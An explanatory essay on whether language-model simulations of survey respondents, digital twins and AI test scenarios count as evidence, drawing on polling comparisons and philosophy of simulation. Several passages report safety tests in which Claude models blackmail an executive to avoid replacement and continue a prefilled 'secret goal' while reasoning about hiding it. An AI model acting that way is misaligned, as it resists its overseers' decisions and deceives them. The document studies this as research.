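# Can language-model simulations of people and fictional agents count as evidence?

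## What does it mean to treat a simulated agent as evidence?

A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When someone asks it to answer or act as a person, the text it produces is a simulation of that person. Social scientists use such simulations in place of survey respondents and experimental participants, and companies use them for market research. AI developers run related simulations on their own products. They place a model in an invented workplace, give it a job and some emails, and record what it does. All of these groups treat the text as evidence about something outside it.

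Treating simulated agents as evidence is already a business. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, reported that Simile, a start-up that builds simulated customers for companies to question, had reached a valuation of $2 billion. Established pollsters are more cautious. In a *Q&A* on threats to polling from Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, its head of methods, Courtney Kennedy, says that Pew interviews only real people and tries out AI respondents purely as an experiment.

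### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given the n tokens before it. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this step many times produces an essay or an email. At a temperature setting of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and higher temperatures raise the chance of picking less likely ones.

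The probabilities come from training. In the first phase, pre-training, a developer adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of books, articles, code and web forums. The result is called a base model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that predicting this text well depends on modelling people. Their example is a story in which Linda asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible next sentence has to fit what each of them wants and the fact that Linda doesn't know he wants the job.

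Post-training is the later training that turns this text predictor into an assistant with a set character. The developer trains the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant to make helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less so. Marks and colleagues favour the view that post-training refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the base model can produce, but they are unsure how complete that account is.

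The other characters remain within reach of a prompt. A persona is the character, described in a prompt, that a model is asked to speak or act as. An invented example:

> You are a 52-year-old woman living in Ohio. You finished high school, work as a dental receptionist and usually vote Republican. How worried are you about the cost of health care? Reply with one of these: very worried, somewhat worried, not too worried, not at all worried.

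The most likely continuation of this text is one of the four options, and that option is the "answer". Because the software draws tokens at random, a second run can give a different answer. Suppose a researcher sends the prompt 50 times and gets "very worried" 47 times and "somewhat worried" three times. A spread this narrow is common. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran 100 combinations of persona and survey question 50 times each on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In 57% of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same, and in 80%, a single answer made up more than 90% of the runs. Real women who fit the description above would disagree with each other much more.

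Post-training seems to be part of the reason. Jang and colleagues also gave base models and their post-trained versions simple random tasks, such as choosing A 70% of the time and B 30%. In all three model families they compared, the post-trained version strayed further from the requested proportions on average, although the base models were not reliable either. These models are fairly old, so the exact figures may not carry over to current ones.

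Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the model, which they call the simulator, from the characters it produces, which exist only while it runs. The receptionist therefore holds no opinion between one run and the next, so the 50 runs are not like 50 interviews with one woman. They illustrate the distinction with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up and asks for the answer. If the user then has the chatbot generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier replies equally well. This happens because no object was fixed at the start, unless the system had written one down somewhere, say in a hidden monologue.

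### Forms of simulation

The simplest form is the silicon sample, a set of survey answers from a model that is given many personas. Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* (2022). Usually each persona answers each question once, and the researcher adds up the answers as a pollster would. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular real person. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes giving the model a prompt with that person's earlier survey answers, interview transcripts and other details, from which it predicts what he or she would say next.

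Other simulations unfold over time. A generative agent is a simulated character run by a language model, with a memory and the ability to plan and act. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, list its usual parts: a persona, a store from which the program retrieves past events, and a planning module. The agent can change its surroundings or talk to other agents. A generative social simulation is a simulated group or society made up of many such agents, like the small artificial town that made the idea famous in 2023.

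The last form comes from AI safety testing, where a simulated trajectory is the full record of what a model said and did in one run of a simulated scenario. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one demonstration in *Agentic misalignment* (2025). Claude Sonnet 3.6 played "Alex", an agent that oversees email at a fictional firm called Summit Bridge and has instructions to promote American competitiveness. Alex reads that a system with a more global outlook will replace it that afternoon. It also finds emails showing that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the switch, is having an affair. It weighs five options in writing, then sends Johnson a message hinting at exposure unless he cancels the replacement. The company, people and affair were invented, but a real model produced the text and clicks while operating a real computer.

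### When a result counts as evidence

A result is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio says how much more probable:

likelihood ratio = P(result | hypothesis true) ÷ P(result | hypothesis false)

Multiplying the odds of a belief by the ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose a city council wants to know whether most residents support a charge for driving into the centre. It has no idea, so it starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. A silicon sample then shows a majority in favour. In past comparisons with real polls, this method showed a majority for 80% of the proposals that residents favoured and 20% of those they did not. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so the odds become 4 to 1, and the council should now put the probability at 80%.

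Now suppose that the model makes its personas agreeable, so that the method reports a majority for 80% of the proposals that residents favour and also for 80% of those they oppose. The ratio is then 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 and the council has learned nothing, although the simulated answers look the same as before. The two probabilities in the ratio can't be found in those answers. They have to come from validation, which means checking simulated results against observations of the target, the thing we want to learn about from the simulation.

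The starting point matters too. Had the council begun at 10%, a ratio of 4 would have raised its estimate only to about 31%.

Running the simulation again adds little evidence, because two samples from one model share that model's errors. Once the council has seen the first result, it can expect the second to agree whatever residents think, so the second has a ratio close to 1. If the two results were independent, given the truth about the residents, the ratios would multiply to 16 and the probability would rise to 94%. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), from the blog of a German research centre, summarises a study that measured consistency separately from agreement with human answers. Steffen Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey on meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with human participants and with samples from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. Their best simulation procedure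 passed 86% of the checks for consistency between waves, against 87% for the human samples, but agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 on average in nearly all of the simulated conditions.

### Three targets

Silicon samples and digital twins use the model as an instrument for studying real people. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes between using that instrument to forecast and using it to measure. A forecast concerns something that people will later be able to count, such as ballots, and it can be good even if nobody interviews voters. A measurement has to be tied to something that exists now, such as public opinion, which is much harder to pin down. Recht is sceptical about silicon samples but grants that language models are excellent at prediction, and says the dispute is about measurement.

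In the Summit Bridge scenario, the model being studied is also the one playing the agent. The open question is whether it behaves the same way in the test as it does in real use.

The target can also be another AI, as when a prompt tells a current model to play a far more capable system of the 2030s. The model writing the text is then a different system from the one it portrays, but it has fiction to draw on. Shanahan and colleagues note that the AI that attacks humans to protect itself is a stock character in science fiction, and that a chatbot will play this character if given a suitable prompt.

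One transcript can be strong evidence about one of these targets and nearly worthless about another. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, how it differed from other AI assistants. They also wrote the start of its private reasoning, an unfinished sentence about taking care not to reveal "my secret goal of". The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", reasoned about how to keep that goal hidden, and then gave the user an ordinary, helpful reply. Making paperclips is a standard example of a bad goal in writing about AI takeover.

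The transcript is good evidence about how Claude Opus 4 continues text. A model that broke off or disowned such half-written confessions would hardly ever produce this transcript, so the likelihood ratio in favour of "this model will play along and keep up the part convincingly" is high. The transcript is next to useless as evidence about future advanced AI systems. The goal came from stories already in the training data, and the model would have written the same words whether or not future systems turn out to hide their goals, so the ratio is about 1.

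Even when the target is the acting model, the transcript's value as evidence depends on the exact hypothesis. The transcript is little evidence that Claude Opus 4 secretly wants paperclips, because the researchers themselves supplied the words "secret goal" and the completion is about as likely without a real goal as with one. Marks and colleagues also find it extremely implausible that the model's post-training would have encouraged such a goal.

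### What a simulation may be used to claim

The easiest claim to support is that something can happen. If the claim is about the model itself, one trajectory can be enough. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote a blackmail message that nobody had told it to write, which shows that it can do this without being told to. The same inference fails for claims about people, because a model can describe behavior that no real person would engage in.

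Claims about direction concern which way an effect goes, for example whether a letter that mentions the neighbours' turnout makes people more likely to vote. Hullman and colleagues express such a hypothesis as an ordering of averages, in which the mean response to one text is higher than the mean response to another. Errors that are the same for both texts cancel out. If every persona overstates its likelihood of voting by ten points whichever letter it reads, the difference between the letters stays the same. If the overstatement is larger for one letter, the difference shrinks, grows or changes sign. Accurate knowledge of people doesn't guarantee accurate effects either. *Bias Cascade* (2026) examines models whose social knowledge matches that of humans but which still fail to reproduce the effects found in experiments.

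A simulation must be more accurate to support a claim about an effect's size than to support one about its direction. A simulation that shows a nine-point effect when the real effect is three points gets the direction right but could still lead a campaign to waste its budget. Hullman and colleagues report that in large comparisons, simulated effects were larger than human ones on average.

The rate of a behavior in simulations depends on which scenarios are tested. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs in a text version of the Summit Bridge scenario. Anthropic had written that scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way for the model to protect its goal, and at the time knew of no such case in real use. The 96% therefore describes that scenario and is little evidence of how often office agents blackmail anyone. A follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), *Agentic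 Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gives the same warning about its own rates, because the search was aimed at finding failures and the scenarios often contain details tailored to the models used in developing them. Error bars do not account for the choice of scenario, since they cover only random variation within a scenario.

How a model is asked also affects how well it estimates how common an opinion is among people. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's output with real US survey results, measuring the distance between them as the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. The distance was 0.46 when they added up the answers of 100 personas, and 0.22 when they asked the model once, without a persona, to state the percentages.

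Claims about why something happens are the hardest to support. Larooij and Törnberg observe that simulations built from interacting agents give sufficient explanations, not necessary ones. If a simulated town becomes segregated because its agents mildly prefer neighbours like themselves, that shows such a preference could produce segregation, but real towns may have become segregated because banks refused loans in certain districts. When the target is an AI model, Lynch and colleagues want to know whether a model that helped with a fraud overlooked the harm or recognised it and went ahead, because the two cases need different safeguards. They look for clues in the model's written reasoning but treat it with caution, because it may not reflect what produced the action.

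How strong the evidence must be also depends on how the researcher uses it. Hullman and colleagues distinguish exploratory from confirmatory use. A researcher who simulates twenty versions of the turnout letter to pick three for a trial with real voters can accept a modest likelihood ratio, because the trial will expose mistakes. Publishing the simulated effect as a finding about voters requires stronger evidence, because no such trial follows. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends that researchers define when their conclusions hold and how far they generalise. For the council's silicon sample, that would mean naming the model and its version, the wording of the prompts, and the kinds of proposal for which the sample had been compared with a real poll.

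## Why might a text predictor carry information about people?

The council's figures of 80% and 20% came from past comparisons with real polls. Such comparisons can show that simulated answers track real ones, but not why. One reason to expect a connection is how developers train language models.

### What pre-training rewards

Predicting a text well depends on modelling the people in it, as in the story about Linda, and the people who write it. Renters and landlords tend to write different things about rent control, so a model that has learned this pattern predicts both kinds of text better. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) make the argument more exact in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. The standard training objective, log loss, gives the model a penalty of −log q when it assigned probability q to the token that appears. If 70% of the renters in the training text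 support rent control and 30% oppose it, a model that puts the probability of support at 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61. The penalty would be 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.9. It is lowest at 0.7, so training pushes the model towards the proportion in the training text.

That proportion describes texts rather than people. If angry renters post more often than contented ones, the model learns mostly what angry renters write. Post-training then shifts the probabilities again, for reasons unrelated to renters. The argument makes it likely that a model contains information about people, but the model's response to a prompt may distort that information.

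Horton and colleagues describe two ways that information about people gets into a model's training text. One is ordinary writing, such as news, reviews and forum posts, in which people show how they behave without analysing it. One of their oldest examples, from Proverbs, is a buyer who runs down the goods and then boasts about the purchase. The other is social science, which states its findings outright. A simulation that reproduces a famous finding may therefore just be repeating text about it from the training data. The presence of a study's materials or results in that data is called training leakage.

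### Algorithmic fidelity

Argyle and colleagues coined the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those in human groups. Their core assumption is that a model contains many distributions of answers, and that a suitable description in the prompt can select a particular group's. On this view a model's biases are useful, because a model that can write with either a Republican's or a Democrat's slant contains information about both groups.

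The same assumption supports their way of correcting for the fact that internet users are not a cross-section of the public:

P(vote) = sum over all backstories of P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

The model supplies the first factor, how people with a given background vote, and a nationally representative survey supplies the second, how common each background is. An excess of young graduates in the training text does no harm in itself, because the researcher decides how many young graduates the sample contains. But if the model is wrong about how older people without degrees vote, reweighting the sample won't correct the error.

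Argyle and colleagues propose four criteria, which a model should meet repeatedly, across different data sources and groups:

- Readers cannot tell the model's responses from human ones.
- Readers can infer key facts about the persona from its responses ("backward continuity").
- The responses follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content ("forward continuity").
- The responses show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behavior as comparable human data ("pattern correspondence").

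In one test, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, listed four words to describe each US political party, as human respondents had done. Evaluators thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists. This satisfies the first criterion, but a fluent caricature of a Republican could also satisfy it, along with both continuity criteria. Only pattern correspondence compares the simulated group with the real group, so it matters most for evidence. Argyle and colleagues set no numerical threshold for it.

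### Homo silicus

Economists often reason about *Homo economicus*, a simplified agent who pursues goals rationally. They give this agent preferences and a budget, put it in a situation and work out mathematically what it would do. Horton and colleagues propose using language models in the same way and call the simulated agent *Homo silicus*. The researcher describes the agent and the situation in words, then runs the model instead of deriving the answer. They consider this closer to economic theory than to data collection, and they accept that any result about people still needs confirmation from people. (All three authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software runs such simulations.)

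Horton and colleagues based one simulation on a 1986 survey by Kahneman and colleagues, in which about 82% of respondents said it was unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. For the simulation, Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 personas ranging from socialist to libertarian and new prices from $16 to $100. The left-leaning personas always called the rise to $20 unfair, the conservative and libertarian ones were more tolerant, and larger rises generally met with more disapproval. The simulation extended the original question to the effects of politics and the size of the rise, and its results are hypotheses that a new survey could test.

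To find out whether GPT-4 was reciting a well-known study, Horton and colleagues repeated the simulation in ten other languages and with other goods, such as bread before a holiday, and the pattern held. But rewording the question can't rule out that the model relies on stereotypes of socialists and libertarians. In about half of the combinations of persona and price, all 100 runs gave the same answer. Horton and colleagues also argue that a language model reproduces the spread of its training data instead of averaging it out. Log loss does push a base model to do this, but the uniform answers in their simulation, like those that Jang and colleagues got from GPT-4o, suggest that post-trained models often don't.

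### Models, experiments and thought experiments

Philosophers were arguing about what simulations can teach long before language models existed. *Experiments versus models* (Morgan, 2005) compares the mathematical models of economics with laboratory experiments. An experiment puts real people in an artificial setting, while a model is an artificial world built from other material, usually mathematics. Morgan thinks this gives experiments two advantages. The first is that it is easier to draw conclusions about people from other people than from equations. The second is that experiments can "confound" researchers, because people in a laboratory can do things that no existing theory explains. A model can only surprise economists, who know what went into it and can trace an unexpected result back to the assumptions. In Edward Chamberlin's 1948 classroom market, participants traded using price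 limits printed on cards. The average price was lower and sales were higher than theory predicted, and Chamberlin came to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium.

A language model doesn't fit neatly on either side of this comparison. It is not made of people, but nobody knows in detail what went into it, so its output can be as hard to explain as Chamberlin's prices. But Chamberlin's result came from people trading, whereas an odd result from simulated traders might reflect something true about traders or a quirk of the model, and we can't tell which from the simulation alone.

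Morgan also discusses Marcel Boumans's warning about "built-in justification". If economists build enough observed behavior into a model, it will fit the observations, but that fit proves little. A language model trained on decades of published experiments raises the same problem on a much larger scale.

A language model isn't made of the same material as people, but Emily Parke's *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege* (2014) rejects any general ranking of experiments above simulations. Parke grants that shared material is often the best guide when we know little about the target, as with a new combination of drugs, but argues that its value depends on the question. Parke's example is Richard Lenski's long-running experiment on twelve populations of *E. coli* bacteria. Biologists have used the same populations to draw conclusions about mutation rates in disease-causing bacteria,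 which are close relatives, and about sudden bursts of change in the fossil record, where most of the organisms were nothing like *E. coli*.

Wendy Parker goes further and argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), that a simulation has a material side of its own because it runs on a physical device, and that this puts it on a par with conventional experiments as a source of knowledge. Parke also credits Parker with the point that shared material doesn't always make an inference stronger. For silicon samples, this means that running a language model is an experiment on a machine, and the results are first of all evidence about that machine. Whether they are also evidence about people depends on whether the model is like people in the ways that matter for the question. A study of how shoppers react to prices requires less likeness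 than a study of how lack of sleep affects judgment.

Thought experiments raise a similar puzzle, because we seem to learn about the world from them without observing it. A physicist might imagine being shut in a box that accelerates through empty space, and work out what would happen inside. Norton (2002) argues in *Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism* that they are ordinary arguments presented vividly. In his view, they start from what we already know, explicitly or tacitly, and can establish only what an argument from the same premises could.

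A silicon sample resembles a thought experiment in that running it adds no new observations of people. A researcher can still learn something new from it, because nobody has read all of the training text or worked out everything that follows from it. But the simulation's premises are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read as statements, so someone who doubts the result can't write them out and look for the false one, as they could with a thought experiment. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, treats this opacity as one of the two central philosophical problems with such simulations, along with the question of what it takes for a model to represent the human mind.

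A hiring simulation by Horton and colleagues shows how an unwritten assumption can change a result. Simulated employers chose between two applicants for a dishwashing job, with or without a minimum wage of $15 an hour. The minimum wage raised the pay of the person hired by about $1.31 an hour. When the prompt also gave $12 as the typical wage for the job, the effect grew to $1.98. One explanation is that, without that figure, the models filled in a typical wage of their own, which may have varied with what the applicants asked for. Horton and colleagues reply that experiments with people have the same weakness. That's fair, but real employers would fill the gap with their own assumptions, which are part of what the study is about.

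Economists have long distrusted simulations because the researcher programs the agents and then reports what they do. Horton and colleagues say that *Homo silicus* is less open to this charge, since the researcher doesn't control the underlying model. But neither the researcher nor the critics can inspect the model's assumptions. As a partial remedy, Horton and colleagues suggest writing a theory into the prompt, such as "You only care about efficiency", and checking in simple cases that the agent follows it. The other assumptions stay hidden, so users have to judge the simulation by its results.

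### The case against substitution

Lin, in *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024), lists six mistakes that researchers make when they treat models as replacements for people:

1. Equating token prediction with human intelligence. Models and brains learn very differently. Models need far more data, for instance, and can lose old abilities when they learn a new task.
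2. Treating a model as the average human. The training text over-represents Western, educated and outspoken people, and developers aim for accurate answers, while human thinking is full of errors and shortcuts.
3. Taking agreement for explanation. When a model's answers match people's, this doesn't show that the same process produced both.
4. Anthropomorphism. Fluent text tempts researchers to credit a model with a mind, and then to count it as a single participant, although it can write from many points of view.
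5. Essentialising identities. A prompt such as "Black woman" treats a label as if it fixed a person's views. Lin prefers fuller descriptions, such as a young entrepreneur from Atlanta with a passion for sustainable fashion.
6. Substituting model data for human evidence. Researchers can't assume that a model answers as the target group would, so they need human data to check it, and that defeats much of the purpose of a substitute.

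Not all of these problems threaten every use of a simulation. Lopsided training text and crude personas make the answers less accurate, and comparing them with human answers can show by how much. The need for human data is a more basic problem, but the council could partly get around it by checking the method on old proposals and then applying it to a new one. Lin objects that attitudes change while the training text stays the same, so past agreement doesn't guarantee present agreement. The value of the old checks therefore depends on how similar the new question is to the old ones. Jessica Hullman wrote in a May 2025 blog post that models may do well at filling in missing survey answers, but she doesn't expect them to do as well when researchers extrapolate to new situations.

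Crockett and Messeri are more concerned about what simulated participants, which they call AI surrogates, could do to a whole field. Supporters hope that surrogates will let cognitive scientists study a wider range of people. *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* warns that investing in them could instead entrench practices that narrow research, while scientists believe that their findings apply more widely than they do. For example, a laboratory that can't afford to interview farmers in Peru might simulate them with a model trained on very little text by such farmers, then announce that its finding holds in Peru. *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, a reply to their article, calls the critique correct but incomplete, because it doesn't distinguish models that replace participants from models that make it easier to study diverse groups of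 real people, for instance by translating a questionnaire. This is a good defence of AI as a research tool, but it doesn't justify simulating the farmers instead of interviewing them.

Even supporters of simulation mostly make modest claims for now. In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that simulation is ready for pilot and exploratory studies and that the obstacles to wider use are tractable.

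### Prediction without a shared process

Lin uses two clocks to illustrate why agreement doesn't amount to explanation. A digital clock and a mechanical one can show the same time, but it would be wrong to infer from the digital clock's display that it has gears. Small changes to a task can sometimes expose such a difference. Lin reports that language models matched people on a standard test of understanding that another person holds a false belief, but struggled when researchers slightly altered the scenarios. Those were models of the GPT-4 generation. Newer ones may well pass the altered versions, but passing wouldn't establish how they did it.

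A language model may not need to resemble a person to be useful for forecasting. A barometer is nothing like a storm, yet a falling barometer is a good sign of rain. In 1953 Milton Friedman defended *Homo economicus* on similar grounds, arguing that economists should judge a model by how useful its results are, not by how realistic its assumptions are. Horton and colleagues defend *Homo silicus* in the same way.

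The defence involves no claim to explain behaviour, at least until other evidence comes in. Horton and colleagues faced this limit when they studied games in which players divide money. They told some agents to maximise the total payout, some to keep the payouts equal and some to maximise their own share. A mixture of these agents predicted human choices in more complicated games far better than agents without instructions did. Horton and colleagues say it is too strong, for now, to infer that real players also come in these types, because nobody knows why a given prompt improves the fit. They do see some hint of it, since giving agents hobbies or favourite TV shows, which no theory connects to the games, barely improved the fit.

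The process behind a prediction can also affect its accuracy when conditions change. A barometer's reading falls when it is carried up a mountain, whatever the weather. Horton and colleagues describe a language model that other researchers trained on taxi rides in New York. It predicted the turns between new pairs of places very accurately, but the street map implied by its predictions omitted real streets and included invented ones, and it did much worse when the researchers introduced detours. A new tax or technology could similarly make a silicon sample's predictions less accurate. Friedman's defence is therefore strongest for forecasts made under conditions like those in which someone has already checked the method.

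### Is a poll a measurement or a forecast?

In October 2026 Recht asked whether a poll is a measurement or a prediction. Many experts believe they can predict elections from the president's approval rating, economic growth and whether the incumbent is running. Pollsters also rely on predictive models, because they can't draw truly random samples and the people who respond differ from those who don't. Recht suspects that pollsters could drop the interviews altogether and still forecast elections well, though the result would no longer be a measurement. A silicon sample could likewise be an excellent forecast without being a measurement.

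Recht also doubts that we know what a poll measures, because we need a theory to connect a percentage of supporters to what individuals think. So when Pew found that simulated and real samples gave different answers, Recht asked which was right and whether we should trust the online panel of real people.

The panel also has errors, but its answers can change when opinion changes, which a measurement requires. Suppose a scandal turns half the supporters of the council's driving charge against it. A poll the following week would pick up at least some of the shift. The same model with the same prompts would produce roughly the same percentages as before. Adding the news to the prompts would probably change the percentages, but only by as much as the model predicts opinion will shift.

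## Do simulated survey samples match real public opinion?

The city council mainly needs an accurate overall percentage. Researchers who compare silicon samples with real surveys also check how particular groups answer, how much people disagree, and which opinions go together. A sample can pass one of these checks and fail the others, and silicon samples have tended to do best on overall percentages.

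### The first comparisons

When Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon samples, they gave GPT-3 descriptions of thousands of real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, and had it predict how each one voted. The predictions matched 90% of the actual choices, according to *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026), a report by the US survey company Verasight. The descriptions included party and ideology, which makes the figure less impressive. Most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate, so a forecaster who knew only each person's party would also have been right most of the time.

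In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers with people's on 1,498 questions from Pew surveys. They measured the difference using the 1-Wasserstein distance, according to Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. For answers on a scale, this is the smallest average number of steps that respondents would have to move for the human answers to match the model's. If a tenth of them had to move two steps, from "very worried" to "not too worried", the distance would be 0.2. According to Verasight's summary, the study found that simulation works much better for majority groups, especially white people, than for others.

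Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 personas based on ANES respondents and asked how warmly they felt towards various social and political groups. In broad terms, the simulated opinions closely resembled the human ones, but they varied far less. A researcher relying on them would underestimate how much people disagree, and would also trust the averages too much, because a survey's margin of error depends on the spread of its answers. If simulated ratings are spread half as widely as real ones, the margin of error is half as wide, as if the survey had reached four times as many people.

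Bisbee and colleagues also checked how feelings varied with characteristics such as age and party. The simulated data differed significantly from the human data in 48% of these relationships, and nearly a third of those, or about 15% of the total, ran in the opposite direction (Porter 2026, *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters*). For example, a simulation might show older people feeling warmer towards a group than younger people do, when they actually feel cooler. The results also changed when they reworded the prompts and when they repeated the same prompt over three months. These percentages come from ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date, so they are weak evidence about current models. However, researchers have since found that models from 2026 also reproduce averages fairly well and relationships poorly.

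### Pew's comparison

Pew Research Center tested whether AI-generated data could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. Its September 2026 study used digital twins, which are models given profile information about the people they stand in for. Smith and five colleagues (2026) conclude in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the resulting surveys estimate public opinion poorly. The surveys were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

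Pew's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Suppose that 65% of older residents and 50% of younger ones oppose the council's driving charge, but a simulation gives 90% and 35%. If the groups are the same size, the overall figure is only five points too high, at 62.5% instead of 57.5%. But the council would think that almost all older residents oppose the charge, when 35% of them don't.

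Pew also found that nearly all simulated respondents gave the same answer to some questions. This could happen if most personas give the model's most likely answer, as GPT-4o's personas did in the repeated runs by Jang and colleagues. If 70% of people in every group hold some view, that view is the most likely answer for every persona, so close to 100% of the simulated sample would express it.

Pew doesn't sell polls, but it isn't neutral, since it holds that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public. Its panel is still a better benchmark than many online surveys, which anyone can join to earn money. In the Pew Research Center Q&A, Kennedy calculates that someone with five AI-run accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece, could make $30,000 a month. If a silicon sample closely matched an open online survey, part of the match might be with answers from other AI systems.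 Pew's respondents can't sign themselves up, have one account each and take fewer than two surveys a month on average.

### Familiar questions and new ones

Pew separately examined "timely and topical" questions, which are a harder test than standard ones because the training text may contain few or no polls about them. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight measured the difference using a system called THESEUS. The system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in the congressional elections, but its error reached 12.8 points when the question was more recent or had received less attention.

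Pollsters often ask about presidential approval and congressional voting, so the good results on these questions may be partly due to poll results in the model's training data. Simulating answers to these questions also has limited practical value, because real polls are already available.

Porter describes similarly uneven results in a 2025 study of Chilean opinion, where simulated answers were very accurate on some measures of trust but much less accurate for other questions and groups.

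Verasight tried to reduce the errors with newer models, combinations of models and live news, but none of these helped, and some made the answers worse. Raising the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 lowered the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. With real people, the same increase would cut the typical random error on a 50% result from about 2.2 points to 0.7. Extra simulated respondents make little difference because nearly all of the error comes from the model, which gives them the same wrong tendencies.

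The choice of model can greatly affect accuracy, though. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Verasight's first report on the subject, Morris (2025) found average errors ranging from 4 points for the best model to 23 for the worst. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* found that even where overall percentages were within four points, subgroup errors averaged about 10 points and could reach 30 for the smallest groups.

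THESEUS had the same problem with political parties. Its average error was 6.6 points overall, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Verasight found that the model's estimates for every group were closer to an even split than the real figures. Suppose there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a policy. A simulation that puts the figures at 60% and 40% still gets the correct total of 50%.

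This is the opposite of Pew's finding that simulations exaggerate group differences. How researchers turn a model's output into percentages may partly explain the disagreement. Suppose a model gives each Republican persona a 70% chance of approving of something and each Democratic persona a 30% chance. If the researcher averages these probabilities, the gap between the parties is 40 points. If the researcher instead counts only each persona's most likely answer, all of the Republicans approve and none of the Democrats do, a gap of 100 points. If the real gap were 60 points, the first method would understate it and the second would exaggerate it.

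### Which answers go together

A sample can have every overall percentage right and still consist of the wrong people. Suppose the council asks 100 residents whether they support the driving charge and whether they want more buses, then puts the same questions to two silicon samples:

| | Real residents | Silicon sample A | Silicon sample B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want the charge and more buses | 40 | 25 | 50 |
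| Want only the charge | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Want only more buses | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Want neither | 40 | 25 | 50 |
| Total for the charge | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total for more buses | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The totals are identical, but in sample A people who support the charge are no more likely than anyone else to want buses, while in sample B the same people support the charge and want buses. If the council plans to spend the revenue on buses, it needs to know how many residents want both, and the table gives three different figures for that.

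Kumagae and Kaneko tested six models for this kind of error, using the 2024 ANES and the US part of the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, religious and political values. They took 100 questions from each survey and represented each respondent as a list of 100 answers. The models received demographic attributes and up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers with each question.

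For each real respondent, Kumagae and Kaneko looked for the simulated respondent with the most similar answers and measured how far apart the two were. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, which only 5% of the real respondents exceed, and compared it with the same figure for real people:

respondent coverage gap = (95th percentile of distances to the nearest simulated respondent) ÷ (95th percentile of distances to the nearest other real respondent)

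A value of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population about as well as another sample of people would. Higher values mean some real people have no close counterpart in the simulation.

The six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the ANES, where lower is better. Kumagae and Kaneko compared them with a crude method that draws each answer at random from the human totals for that question and ignores the other questions, as in sample A. This method scored 1.16 and 1.25, better than every model.

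The crude method had a large advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted it to the same people they used for scoring, whereas the models had to estimate the totals. When the researchers corrected the models' totals to match the human ones, the scores improved to between 1.13 and 1.15 on the first survey and between 1.18 and 1.23 on the second, slightly better than the random draws. The models therefore contain some information about which answers go together. But a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method that also reproduces the correlation between each pair of questions, did much better, with scores of 1.04 and 1.09.

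The models failed in different ways. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B mostly produced typical respondents and left out unusual ones. On the ANES, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B tended to produce combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent.

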